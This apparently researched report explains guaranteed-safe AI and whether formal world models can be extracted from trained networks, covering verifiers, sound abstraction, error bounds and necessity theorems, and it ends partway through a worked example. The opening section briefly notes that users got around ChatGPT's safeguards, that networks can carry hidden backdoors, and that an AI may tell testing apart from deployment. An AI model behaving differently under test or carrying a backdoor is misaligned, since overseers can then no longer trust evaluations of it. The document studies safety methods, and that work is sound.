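# Extracting formal world models from trained AI systems for guaranteed-safe AI

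## Why does guaranteed-safe AI need an explicit world model?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee about the harm they can do. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and several of the seventeen authors had already been working on versions of the idea separately. The paper calls for AI developers to meet the kind of standard that makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants already face, where the developer has to show with numbers that the system is safe enough.

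Developers currently rely mostly on testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour and the developer fixes what they find. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. A saboteur can also give a network a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. Testing also assumes that the inputs a system meets in use will resemble those in the test, so it gives no protection against a system that can tell the two apart.

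Their alternative combines the AI with three other components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects the world. It predicts what happens next, given the state of the world and an action. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that checks, or at least bounds, how far the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. It issues a certificate that outsiders can audit. The strongest certificate is a formal proof covering all inputs. Weaker versions put an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or estimate that limit, with the estimate improving as the verifier gets more computing time.

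The AI can stay a black box in this scheme because the verifier only has to approve its outputs. The main risk is instead an incorrect world model. The proof holds "relative to the world model", so it applies to the world only as far as the model is right. The definition therefore also requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of allowing for too many possible outcomes.

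### Outputs and outcomes

Some safety properties can be verified without a world model. If an AI controls an insulin pump, a verifier can check that the pump never delivers more than ten units in an hour by examining the controller alone, because that rule concerns only the controller's outputs. To check that the patient's blood sugar never falls dangerously low, the verifier also needs a description of how insulin affects this patient in their current condition, since the same dose can be right after a meal and dangerous before one. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that without a world model one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, and that most of what people mean by "harm" is a relation between inputs and outcomes.

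Four terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by trial and reward, make this more exact. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, here blood sugar, insulin still active, and food on the way. An action is something the system can do, here give a dose. The transition function, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action taken. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, based on what it has observed and its goal. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a policy needs only the present state and the goal in the simplest case, where the environment is fixed and known, the agent sees all of it, and the past matters only through the present state. In messier settings, the policy has to work from the whole history.

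Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as any approximation of the transition function whose error stays below a known bound. This definition is narrower than some others. A network that represents where the pieces stand on a chessboard has a world model in this sense only if it can also predict what the board will look like after a move.

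Given these parts, a verifier can in principle work mechanically. It starts from a state, computes the policy's action, uses the transition function to find which states could follow and how likely each one is, and repeats. If the total probability of ever reaching a forbidden state stays under the limit, the policy passes. Real verifiers use more efficient methods because the number of paths grows too quickly to check each one, but they all still need something that specifies which states could follow.

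A world model needs only enough detail to express the specification, so a model for the pump can leave out the patient's taste in music. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model give a set of possible behaviours for each person rather than a precise prediction, and that the policy be required to be safe under all of them. They also show how uncertainty about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% after a hundred steps but only about 37% after a thousand, so a model that is good enough for a short task may not be good enough for a long one.

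### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of supplying a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked. The insulin examples below are illustrations added by this report.

- Level 0: there is no world model. Assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and the design of the AI.
- Level 1: the world model is a black-box simulator that somebody has trained, such as a neural network that has seen many patients' records and predicts the next blood-sugar reading.
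- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, meaning models that state what causes what and how strongly. People test the system by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made, for instance those in the scientific literature.
- Level 3: the world model is one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps produced with the help of machine learning, which human experts have audited in full. For the pump, physiologists would have gone through every equation.
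- Level 4: the world model is formally verified as a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. A sound abstraction is a simpler model that allows for everything the detailed system could do, so that whatever is safe in the simple model is safe in the detailed one.
- Level 5: there is again no world model, but for the opposite reason. The specification holds in every possible world, so it makes no difference which one is ours.

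The paper sorts these approaches into those that count as guaranteed-safe, those that may count depending on details, and those that do not. Most of the sorting follows from its definition of guaranteed-safe AI. Level 0 does not count because it gives a verifier nothing to reason from. Levels 3 and 4 match the definition, and Level 5 fits because the definition accepts a set of world models, which can be the set of all of them. At least some versions of Level 2 must count, since the paper names Yoshua Bengio's research agenda as a central example of guaranteed-safe AI and says it would yield a Level 2 model, or Level 4 with further checks.

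A Level 1 world model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function, so a verifier could try to prove things relative to it. But Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to audit the world model and trust it, and they warn that many machine-learning methods give confident but wrong answers in unfamiliar situations. A proof relative to such a model would inherit all its mistakes, and nobody could see where they were. None of the construction methods that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss aims as low as Level 1. Engineers writing a model by hand would reach Level 4 or 5, and language models writing probabilistic programs would reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4.

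Hand-written models exist for aircraft controllers, self-driving cars and epidemics, but "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" expresses doubt that people can write adequate ones unaided for the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. Machine learning copes better with messy domains, but it tends to produce Level 1 models. Extraction is appealing because it would take a system that has already learned how its environment works and produce a formal world model from it, written in a mathematical or programming language with exact meaning. It could use the system's weights (the numbers that training sets), its activations (the values it computes as it runs) or simply its choices. If extraction worked, it would turn a Level 1 simulator into a world model at Level 3 or above.

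Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated for an explicit world model. A model can include uncertainty about its own predictions, and every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both replies seem right, though neither makes an adequate model easier to get. They also argue that an AI could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans only if sufficiently accurate models of the world were possible. This is a good argument that some system could predict the world accurately, but it doesn't show that the predictor would be in a form that people can read or a verifier can use. Extraction would have to convert it into such a form.

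### The Open Agency Architecture

The most ambitious design for a world model came before the 2024 framework, from the same lead author. In December 2022, David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, posted *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a plan for an AI that would help humanity end the "acute risk period" without adding catastrophic risks of its own. That period is roughly the years in which somebody could build a catastrophic AI and nothing reliable would stop them. The plan separates three jobs that end-to-end training combines: learning a world model and finding out what people want, planning against that model, and acting in real time.

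The world model is central to this approach. AI services called modellers would draft parts of it from scientific data, and humans would review the drafts much as programmers review each other's code. A version-control system would record who had approved what. Other AI services would help people state their wishes in the model's formal language. A policy would then be trained inside the model, and a verifier would have to prove bounds on its behaviour before anyone deployed it.

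davidad also wants the model to be "infra-Bayesian", which here means that it uses a range of probability distributions instead of one, and the proof holds for the worst of them. According to a commenter under the post, the hope is that the range is wide enough that any harmful scheme looks harmful in at least one of the models, and narrow enough that some useful policy still passes. The commenter added that this step involves a lot of work that isn't obvious, and that if it can succeed at all, there ought to be a toy example of it succeeding.

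*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, April 2023), which davidad proofread, compares the world model to a cross between Google Earth and two video games. The model would cover every scale from quantum chemistry upwards, and humans would check it line by line. Kolly and Segerie report davidad's view that building it would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Davidad's Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is the bet that such a model can be both accurate enough and fully understood by people.

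One commenter under *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulation, objected that simulating a single cube one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of cores. Another replied that the world model is meant to be a coarse projection of the world, not a simulation of it. That largely answers the objection about computing time, but it leaves open how coarse the model can be before it rules out everything useful. In a review about two years after the plan appeared, one of the post's co-authors named the complete lack of prototypes as the biggest worry.

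davidad has since moved on from the draft. A note of March 2024 at the top of the post describes it as largely outdated by Safeguarded AI, the programme that davidad went on to lead at ARIA, a British government research agency. davidad no longer uses "Open Agency Architecture" as a proper name but still regards the newer programme as an instance of one.

### Extract or build

According to Kolly and Segerie, the Open Agency Architecture is motivated partly by the assumption that reverse-engineering an arbitrary trained model will not be feasible, and that building an understandable world model step by step would be easier. Turan, Collins and colleagues, including davidad, repeat this assumption in a May 2023 roadmap for an arbitrary AGI, an AI that can do most of what humans can. Neither text gives a long argument for it. In the original post on the architecture, davidad is a little more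 open to extraction, calling scientific sufficiency much more plausible than getting hidden knowledge out of an end-to-end policy but noting that the two lines of research overlap a good deal.

By contrast, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that neural networks owe their power to how well they learn. Because a network responds smoothly to small changes in its parameters, training can improve it a little at a time, whereas a search through all possible computer programs has no such gradual changes to guide it. Once training has found a good algorithm, they say, ordinary software could run it just as efficiently: "The black box helps for learning, not for execution." They therefore propose letting the network learn, turning what it has learned into code, proving that the code meets its specification, and deploying the code.

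Tegmark and Omohundro see two ways to get the code. A language model could write it directly, as physicists write down how objects fall. But they worry that a model may need to be at least at the level of AGI to turn all of its own black-box knowledge into code, and by then it could be too late. The other way is to give a second AI full access to the first one's network and have it work out what the network does. This is mechanistic interpretability, which studies what a network computes by examining and altering its internal parts. In 2023 they were optimistic because the field was moving quickly, though they admitted that humans with hand-crafted techniques were still doing most of the work.

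They want to extract more than a world model, including the algorithms by which a system acts. Dalrymple and colleagues, whose paper both men also co-wrote, give a reason to think the world model is the easier target. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is far more complex. Similarly, a readable model of an environment may be much easier to obtain than a readable policy that performs well in it. Dalrymple and colleagues call this an empirical question whose answer could differ between domains. They have good reason to, since the workings of a hospital ward can't be described as briefly as the rules of chess.

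Richens and colleagues argue that an accurate world model can be extracted from any sufficiently capable agent. They prove a theorem to that effect which uses only the agent's choices, so nobody has to interpret its internals. They say this could help proposals like guaranteed-safe AI, which would otherwise stall if AI systems learned to act in complex environments faster than people learned to model them. If they are right, the builders' assumption that extraction is hopeless looks too hasty, at least for the environments the theorem covers.

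*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists both distilling learned knowledge into verified code and building verifiable world models, without choosing between them. The list came out of a 2025 conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Song, Xue and colleagues expect distillation to capture only part of what a system knows, just as a physicist can program a rocket-steering algorithm but not the image processing that lets her recognise her mother. They also wrote that no existing method could give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems.

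*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a middle position between extracting a world model from a finished network and writing one from scratch. Agents would refine a predictive model as they learn and, alongside it, build a symbolic abstraction of that model for a verifier to work on. Developers would have to train their agents this way from the beginning, so the proposal offers little for networks that already exist.

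## What would an extracted model have to be like for a safety proof to rest on it?

A verifier uses a world model the same way whether somebody extracted, wrote or trained it. The resulting proof can fail in several ways, and each implies a condition the model has to meet.

1. The model predicts the effects of actions, including actions that nobody took in the training data.
2. Its variables can express the safety specification.
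3. It covers the states that a capable planner would reach.
4. Its error has a known bound, or it errs on the side of allowing too much.
5. A verifier can compute with it.
6. If people trust the model because the network behind it is competent, the model is faithful to that network.

Conditions 1 to 5 apply to any world model, and condition 6 only to an extracted one.

### A water tank

This invented example is small enough to check by hand. A pump fills a tank 100 cm deep through a valve that shuts by itself whenever the tank is at least half full, and households draw water from the tank. In each time step, the level rises by 5 cm if the pump is on and the valve is open. Otherwise it falls by 5 cm, unless the tank is already empty. At the end of each step, a working valve has a 0.001 probability of sticking open permanently. An AI can see whether the valve works and can stop the pump, which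 then stays off. The tank starts half full, and the specification is that it never overflows.

The water level can be any number from 0 to 100, so the tank has infinitely many detailed states, but four abstract states are enough for a proof.

| Abstract state | What it covers | Next state if the pump runs | Next state if the AI stops the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Pump on, valve works, any level | Working (0.999) or Stuck (0.001) | Stopped |
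| Stuck | Pump on, valve stuck open, any level | Stuck or Overflow, with no probabilities given | Stopped |
| Stopped | Pump off, any level | Not possible | Stopped |
| Overflow | Water has spilled | Overflow | Overflow |

A cut-off policy runs the pump until the valve sticks, then stops it. In the model, Working leads to Working or Stuck. From Stuck, the policy stops the pump, which leads to Stopped, and Stopped leads only to itself. The tank is therefore always in one of these three states, so it never overflows. The real tank doesn't overflow either, because the pump is off before a stuck valve can let in more water.

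A policy that never stops the pump fails the check because Stuck can lead to Overflow, but the verifier can still bound the risk. In the worst case the model allows, water spills in the step after the valve sticks, so the probability of an overflow within 1,000 steps is at most 1 − 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 63.2%. The real tank takes another 11 or 12 steps to fill after the valve sticks, so its true probability is slightly lower, about 62.8%.

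If the model lacks the transition from Working to Stuck, Working always leads back to itself. The verifier then proves that under the always-on policy, the tank stays in Working forever and never overflows. The proof is valid, but the real tank still has a 63% chance of overflowing within 1,000 steps. The developer might even prefer this policy now, since it needs no sensor on the valve.

A learned model could easily lack this transition. A log of 500 steps has a 61% chance of containing no stuck valve, and while the valve works, a model without the transition predicts the next state correctly 99.9% of the time.

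### Actions and variables

A network can predict well without having captured what an action does. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes an attempt to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk, so that hospitals could treat them as outpatients. Asthmatics with pneumonia had a lower risk of dying, but only because doctors treated them quickly and aggressively. A model that learned this pattern might have suggested treating asthmatics as outpatients. Its predictions would have been right for asthmatics who got the usual treatment, but the decision whether to admit them depended on what would happen without it.

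A proof that a discharge policy is safe relative to such a model would be worthless for these patients. The model must predict the outcome of every action the policy could choose, including unusual ones. Logs of the tank could have the same gap. If human operators had always stopped the pump as soon as the valve stuck, the logs would contain no data on a stuck valve with the pump running.

A verifier can check a specification only if it can be stated in the model's variables. A network trained to keep the tank's electricity bill low might track pumping hours and ignore the water level, and then no extraction method could recover a variable for "overflow". *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on world-model safety, makes this point about models that learn only what their task rewards. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ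 in something the agent needs to choose between safe actions. The game-playing system MuZero plans with a model of this kind, which predicts rewards and good moves without reconstructing the board or screen.

But Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract set of states can make specifications easier to express and proofs easier to find, while making the model somewhat less accurate. The four-state tank model, for instance, doesn't include a number for the water level.

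### States that a planner would reach

Planning makes the coverage condition hard to meet. A planner looks for the actions with the best predicted outcome, and some predictions look good only because the model is wrong. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures how often this happens in published world models that predict the features of future images. One standard planner works in 30 rounds. In each round it samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, and samples the next round's sequences around those. On a task that involves steering through a door between two rooms, its success rate reached 56% after 11 rounds and then fell to 39% after 30, even though the predicted outcomes improved throughout.

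Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. No score based on the model's own predictions reliably identified the failures. The best reached 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Limiting the planner to actions within the range of the training data didn't solve the problem. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, only 3% of actions fell outside that range before the limit was applied, and the failure rate stayed at 16% afterward. Most of the failures in that task came from ordinary actions in combinations that the model mispredicted.

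An added check, which compares each plan's actions with the changes the model predicts, raised success on the door task from 39% to 76%, but it does not provide a bound that a proof could use. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) reports a similar problem with a different kind of planner. That planner pushes the model into states that were rare or absent in training, where small errors grow as the plan gets longer. The paper's remedy is to train the model further on the states its planner produces.

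A developer who searches for a policy that passes the verifier is running the same kind of search as a planner, even though the verifier itself doesn't plan. With the faulty tank model, searching for the cheapest policy that passes would produce the always-on one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut it has rarely visited, and its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data didn't include the forklifts there. The paper proposes that the verifier mark such a route as uncertified, which requires the model to keep track of where its data came from.

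### Sound abstraction

The four-state model is safe to use because it allows for everything the tank can do. Dalrymple and colleagues define this property, sound abstraction, in a footnote with three ingredients:

- The detailed dynamics f : X → ΔX gives, for each detailed state in the set X, a probability distribution over the next detailed state.
- The abstraction relation a : X → 𝒫A gives, for each detailed state, the set of abstract states that stand for it.
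- The abstract dynamics g : A → ΔA gives, for each abstract state in the set A, a distribution over the next abstract state.

The abstraction is sound if f ; a ⪯ a ; g, where the semicolon means "and then". On the left, f takes a step of the real system and a translates the result into abstract states. On the right, a translates the starting state first, and then g takes a step of the abstract model. The inequality requires the right side to allow for everything the left side can produce. Actions don't appear because f and g already include a fixed policy.

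The footnote doesn't define the symbol ⪯, but *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) gives a definition that fits. Its models can list several distributions for one state, which the tank needs for Stuck and which Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition of a world model also allows. A detailed state and the abstract state that stands for it must agree on every basic property that a specification can mention, such as whether water has spilled. For every distribution μ that the detailed state could follow, the abstract state must also list a distribution μ′ with μ(S) ≤ μ′(S) for every closed set S. A set is closed if, whenever it contains a detailed state, it also contains the abstract states that stand for it. Chadha and Viswanathan prove that any safety property of the abstract model then holds in the detailed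 one. The reverse doesn't follow, since the abstract model may allow accidents that can't really happen.

In the tank, a stuck valve at 60 cm leads to Stuck and a stuck valve at 97 cm leads to Overflow. The abstract model doesn't distinguish the two levels, but it lists both outcomes, so it covers both cases. After the deletion, the real tank still moves from Working to Stuck with probability 0.001, but the model gives that move a probability of zero, so the inequality fails. This failure can't be detected from the model alone, because f appears only on the left side of the inequality.

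Proving that a model is sound requires a description of the detailed system, which engineers often have. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) builds finite models of noisy physical systems and proves that they are sound. If a controller can reach its goal and avoid danger with a certain probability in the finite model, it can do so in the detailed system with at least that probability. Nobody has such a description for a hospital or an economy.

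In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) start from a policy that a network has learned in an environment with unknown dynamics. They train a second network to produce a finite model of the environment and a simplified policy, with bounds on how far the model can differ from the environment. This comes close to what guaranteed-safe AI needs from extraction, but the guarantee is limited. In a later version of the method, *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), the bounds are averages over the states that the simplified policy visits in the long run. They apply only while that policy is in use, so a developer who switches to another policy needs new bounds. An average can also hide a large error in a rare state, such as one where a valve is stuck.

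### How errors add up

A model that isn't sound can still support a proof if its error is small enough. If the chance of an error per step is ε, the bound from Dalrymple and colleagues gives a guarantee of (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. Over 1,000 steps, cutting ε from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the guarantee from about 0.368 to about 0.905. A guarantee of 0.99 over the same number of steps would require an ε of about 0.00001.

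The formula requires the chance of an error to be at most ε at every step, whatever happened in earlier steps. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, errors at different steps could fall on separate runs, and the guarantee drops to 1 − nε, which is zero when ε = 0.001 and there are 1,000 steps.

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves a closely related result. If matching states in two systems behave the same up to a probability of ε per step, the chance of any observable event within k steps differs between the systems by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The paper also shows that no smaller bound holds in general, using one system that never reaches a bad state and another that moves into it with probability ε at each step. The faulty tank model and the real tank under the always-on policy are nearly such a pair, except that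 the real tank takes a dozen steps to fill.

The bound works well over short periods. In one example, Bian and Abate simplify a weather model by dividing humidity into 1,000 bands and calculate the chance of two rainy days in a row within the next three days. The simplified model gives 0.3654 with a margin of 0.003, and the exact answer is 0.3658.

Any per-step error ε quoted for an extracted model has to come with a definition, because under some definitions a small ε doesn't make the model safe to rely on. Bian and Abate examine a looser definition from earlier work, which compares only the probabilities of entering a group of similar states. The group can be a long chain in which each state behaves almost like its neighbour but the two ends behave in opposite ways. If one system enters the chain at one end and the other system enters at the other end, under this definition the difference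 between them is zero. Yet two steps later, the probability of having reached the bad state is 1 for one system and 0 for the other.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before each extension. This makes each proof easier, but ten periods of 100 steps have the same combined bound on risk as one period of 1,000 steps. The risk falls only if somebody checks the model against the world between periods and corrects it.

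### People without predictions

Many safety specifications depend on what people do. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an AGI. Their solution is to list a person's possible behaviours instead of predicting one. This is a form of nondeterminism, in which the model includes the possibilities but not their probabilities. The tank model already treats Stuck this way. Under Chadha and Viswanathan's formal definition, a specification holds only if it holds under every "scheduler", or rule for choosing among the possibilities, so the proof does not depend on predicting the person correctly.

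Assuming the worst case weakens the guarantee. If a human operator can override the AI and keep the pump running after the valve has stuck, then in the worst case the operator always does so, and the cut-off policy is no better than the always-on one. The best bound on the probability of an overflow within 1,000 steps rises from zero to about 63%. If the model instead assumed that operators override the AI after one in a hundred failures, the bound would be about 0.6%, but the proof would then depend on a guess about how operators behave.

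The developer can get a stronger guarantee by shortening the list of things the operator might do, ideally by changing the tank as well as the model. A lock that physically prevents anyone from running the pump with a stuck valve would bring the bound back to zero, while a rule forbidding it would do so only if operators obey it. Stating assumptions about the operator in a list seems better than leaving them inside a learned model of the operator, since an auditor can at least see them and ask whether they are true. But if the list has to include everything a person could do to sabotage the tank, there may be no useful policy that passes.

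### Models small enough to check

Verification programs can check probabilistic models like the tank in time that grows polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts. Ten independent tanks with four states each have about a million combined states, and thirty have more than 10¹⁸. According to *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, the computation needed to search such large sets of states exhaustively is one reason why methods that guarantee a correct policy remain impractical in open-ended settings. An extracted model that reproduced every detail of a large network would also have too many states to search exhaustively in practice.

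A coarser model is quicker to check but rejects more safe policies. For example, a slower controller that stops the pump five steps after the valve sticks would be safe, because the tank needs at least 11 steps to overflow. The four-state model can't prove that this controller is safe, because it allows Stuck to lead to Overflow immediately.

Chadha and Viswanathan give an automatic procedure for finding the right level of detail. A program starts with a coarse model and looks for a counterexample, meaning a small part of the model that violates the specification. It then checks whether the detailed system could behave that way. If it could, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, the program splits the abstract states that caused the false alarm and tries again. For the slower controller, it would have to divide Working and Stuck by water level. Finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete,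 so no fast general method is known, but a program can quickly find one that would stop being a counterexample if any part were removed. The procedure needs the detailed system to check against, just as a proof of soundness does.

### Faithfulness and accuracy

Faithfulness is how closely an extracted model matches what the network computes, and accuracy is how closely it matches the world. Suppose a network learns about the tank from a log in which the valve never sticks, and so assigns zero probability to the valve sticking. A perfect extraction produces the four-state model without that transition. This model is completely faithful, but it supports the false proof that the always-on policy is safe. If an engineer adds the transition, the model becomes more accurate and less faithful.

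A network can also predict accurately without having learned the underlying law. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network that predicted the paths of planets very accurately. Fitting a simple formula to the forces it predicted produced a nonsensical law instead of Newton's law of gravity. An extracted model that faithfully reproduced those forces would be a poor basis for a proof about a spacecraft, however accurately the network predicted the paths of planets.

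Whether an extracted model's faithfulness to the network matters depends on why people trust the model. If experts have checked every transition, as with Dalrymple and colleagues' Level 3 models, it doesn't matter where the model came from. But if people trust it because the network has predicted the tank correctly for ten years, that record supports the model only where the two agree. Agreement on 99.9% of steps isn't enough if the stuck valve is in the other 0.1%.

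An extraction tool that rounds small probabilities down to zero could therefore turn a correct network into the same faulty four-state model. Comparing the extracted model with the network would expose the rounding. But if the network had never learned that the valve can stick, the comparison would show no error, and only evidence about the tank could reveal the mistake.

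## Does competence force a system to contain a recoverable world model?

An extraction tool can recover only what a system has learned, so extraction depends on whether capable systems have to learn how their environment works. Several results, called necessity theorems, prove that any system with a stated level of competence must contain certain information about its environment. The early theorems guarantee very little information. The recent ones guarantee an approximation of the whole transition function, which a verifier needs, but they assume far more competence.

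### The internal model principle

The internal model principle comes from control theory, the study of devices that keep a quantity at a set value. Suppose a car on cruise control is climbing a steady hill that would slow it by 2 km/h every second. A simple controller opens the throttle in proportion to the shortfall in speed, adding enough to gain 0.5 km/h per second for each km/h below the target. The car then settles at 4 km/h below the target, because a smaller shortfall wouldn't produce enough throttle to balance the hill. Engineers remove this error with an integrator, which keeps a running total of the shortfall and adds throttle in proportion to it. The total settles only when the car is back at its target speed and the throttle added by the integrator exactly balances the hill.

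Once the shortfall is zero, the integrator keeps producing a constant signal by itself. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) calls it an internal model of the disturbance because its equation, θ̇ = 0, can generate any constant signal. Control theorists have shown that such a model is necessary, and often sufficient, for cancelling constant disturbances.

More generally, according to Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, a system that adapts to a class of disturbances must contain a subsystem that can generate all of them. Francis and Wonham proved the best-known version in the mid-1970s, for linear systems already divided into a controller and the plant it controls. Their theorem requires the regulation to be robust, meaning that it survives small changes in the system. Sontag points out that some such condition is necessary, because a system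 that always outputs zero regulates perfectly without containing any model. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) extends the principle to systems with several inputs and outputs and gives a necessary and sufficient condition.

Inspecting the cruise control would reveal a model of the hill that contains only one fact, that the slope stays the same. The internal model principle doesn't guarantee a model of how the throttle affects the car. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) describes the usual setting, in which the environment is a source of disturbances that the controller can't influence. Wonham called it a "convenient fiction". A safety proof depends mainly on the effects of the system's own actions, so this kind of model is of little use to a verifier.

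### The good regulator theorem

As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises Conant and Ashby's theorem, a good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, measured by its entropy, and has no unnecessary randomness or complexity. *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proved that such a regulator's behaviour is a deterministic function of the system's state, so the regulator does the same thing whenever the system is in the same state. Conant and Ashby counted that function as a model of the system.

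However, the function can be constant. Suppose a guard has to keep the number of visitors to a building as predictable as possible, and can see the queue before deciding whether to unlock the door. Keeping the door locked every day always gives zero visitors, and no rule is simpler. A guard who does this is a good regulator by this definition, but nobody could learn anything about the queues from the guard's behaviour. Richens and colleagues make the same objection and conclude that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model.

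*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) adds that the original paper's title also overstates the result because the proof covers only regulators that aren't "unnecessarily complex". Its replacement theorem covers every good regulator, and counts a system as having a model if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that change consistently with the model. That model can be trivial, which is how the theorem handles cases like the locked door. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) also considers the original premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. For extraction, the original theorem offers only a fixed rule that maps states to responses and makes no predictions.

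### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, recover much more information by assuming a much more competent agent. Their agent makes one decision based on some observations and receives a known utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The environment is a causal Bayesian network, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent must decide well in the original environment and after interventions on it, such as fixing a variable at some value, shifting it, or doing either with a certain probability. It knows which intervention has taken place but cannot retrain.

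Good decisions under interventions reveal probabilities, as a small example shows. Suppose that treating a ward is worthwhile only if more than 10% of the patients have a disease, and that an unknown fraction P of them have it. Someone tells a perfect decision-maker that a drug has already cured each sick patient with probability q. It should keep treating the ward while (1 − q)P is above 0.1, so if it stops when q reaches 75%, P must be 40%. Richens and Everitt generalise this into an algorithm that finds the mixtures of interventions at which the agent's decision changes and uses them to reconstruct the whole network.

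Richens and Everitt prove that, for an agent that always decides optimally, the algorithm recovers every arrow and every probability among the variables that influence the utility, including variables the agent never observes. The only exceptions are environments with finely tuned probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of the best expected utility, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the algorithm may miss weak causal links. They also demonstrate the recovery in simulations of 1,000 random environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

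This would be valuable for the variables it covers. An agent that still made good decisions after asthmatics' treatment changed would have to represent that the treatment kept them alive, unlike the pneumonia model that rated them as low-risk. But the theorem requires competence under interventions on every variable in the environment and assumes the agent's decision doesn't affect that environment. That excludes most of what a verifier wants to check. Richens and Everitt expected that others could lift the second restriction. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan did so in 2025 for agents that make a sequence of decisions.

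### Pursuing many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues instead keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem covers the remaining case, deriving a world model from a policy and the goals given to it.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the true state, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. A sub-goal is a set of states or actions to bring about now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair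 a machine, with each repair action producing the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault.

Competence has two parameters, a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. Given a goal and the history so far, the agent's policy always returns the same action.

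Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For any failure rate δ below 1, the bound shrinks as n grows. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have learned accurate probabilities if it stays within that failure rate on deep enough goals. When δ is small and n is large, the error falls faster, roughly as δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n. These results do not depend on the agent's architecture or training.

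### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose someone wants to know the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. They give the agent a goal with two branches. In one, it starts with action a and must then, over N tries of a in s, reach s′ at most k times. In the other, it starts with a different action b and must reach s′ more than k times. The agent has unlimited time to return to s between tries and can't change the odds of any try, so its only decision is which branch is more likely to succeed. Its first action reveals which one it chose.

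The table shows the chances for ten tries when P is 0.3.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | b |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | b |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | b |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | a |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | a |

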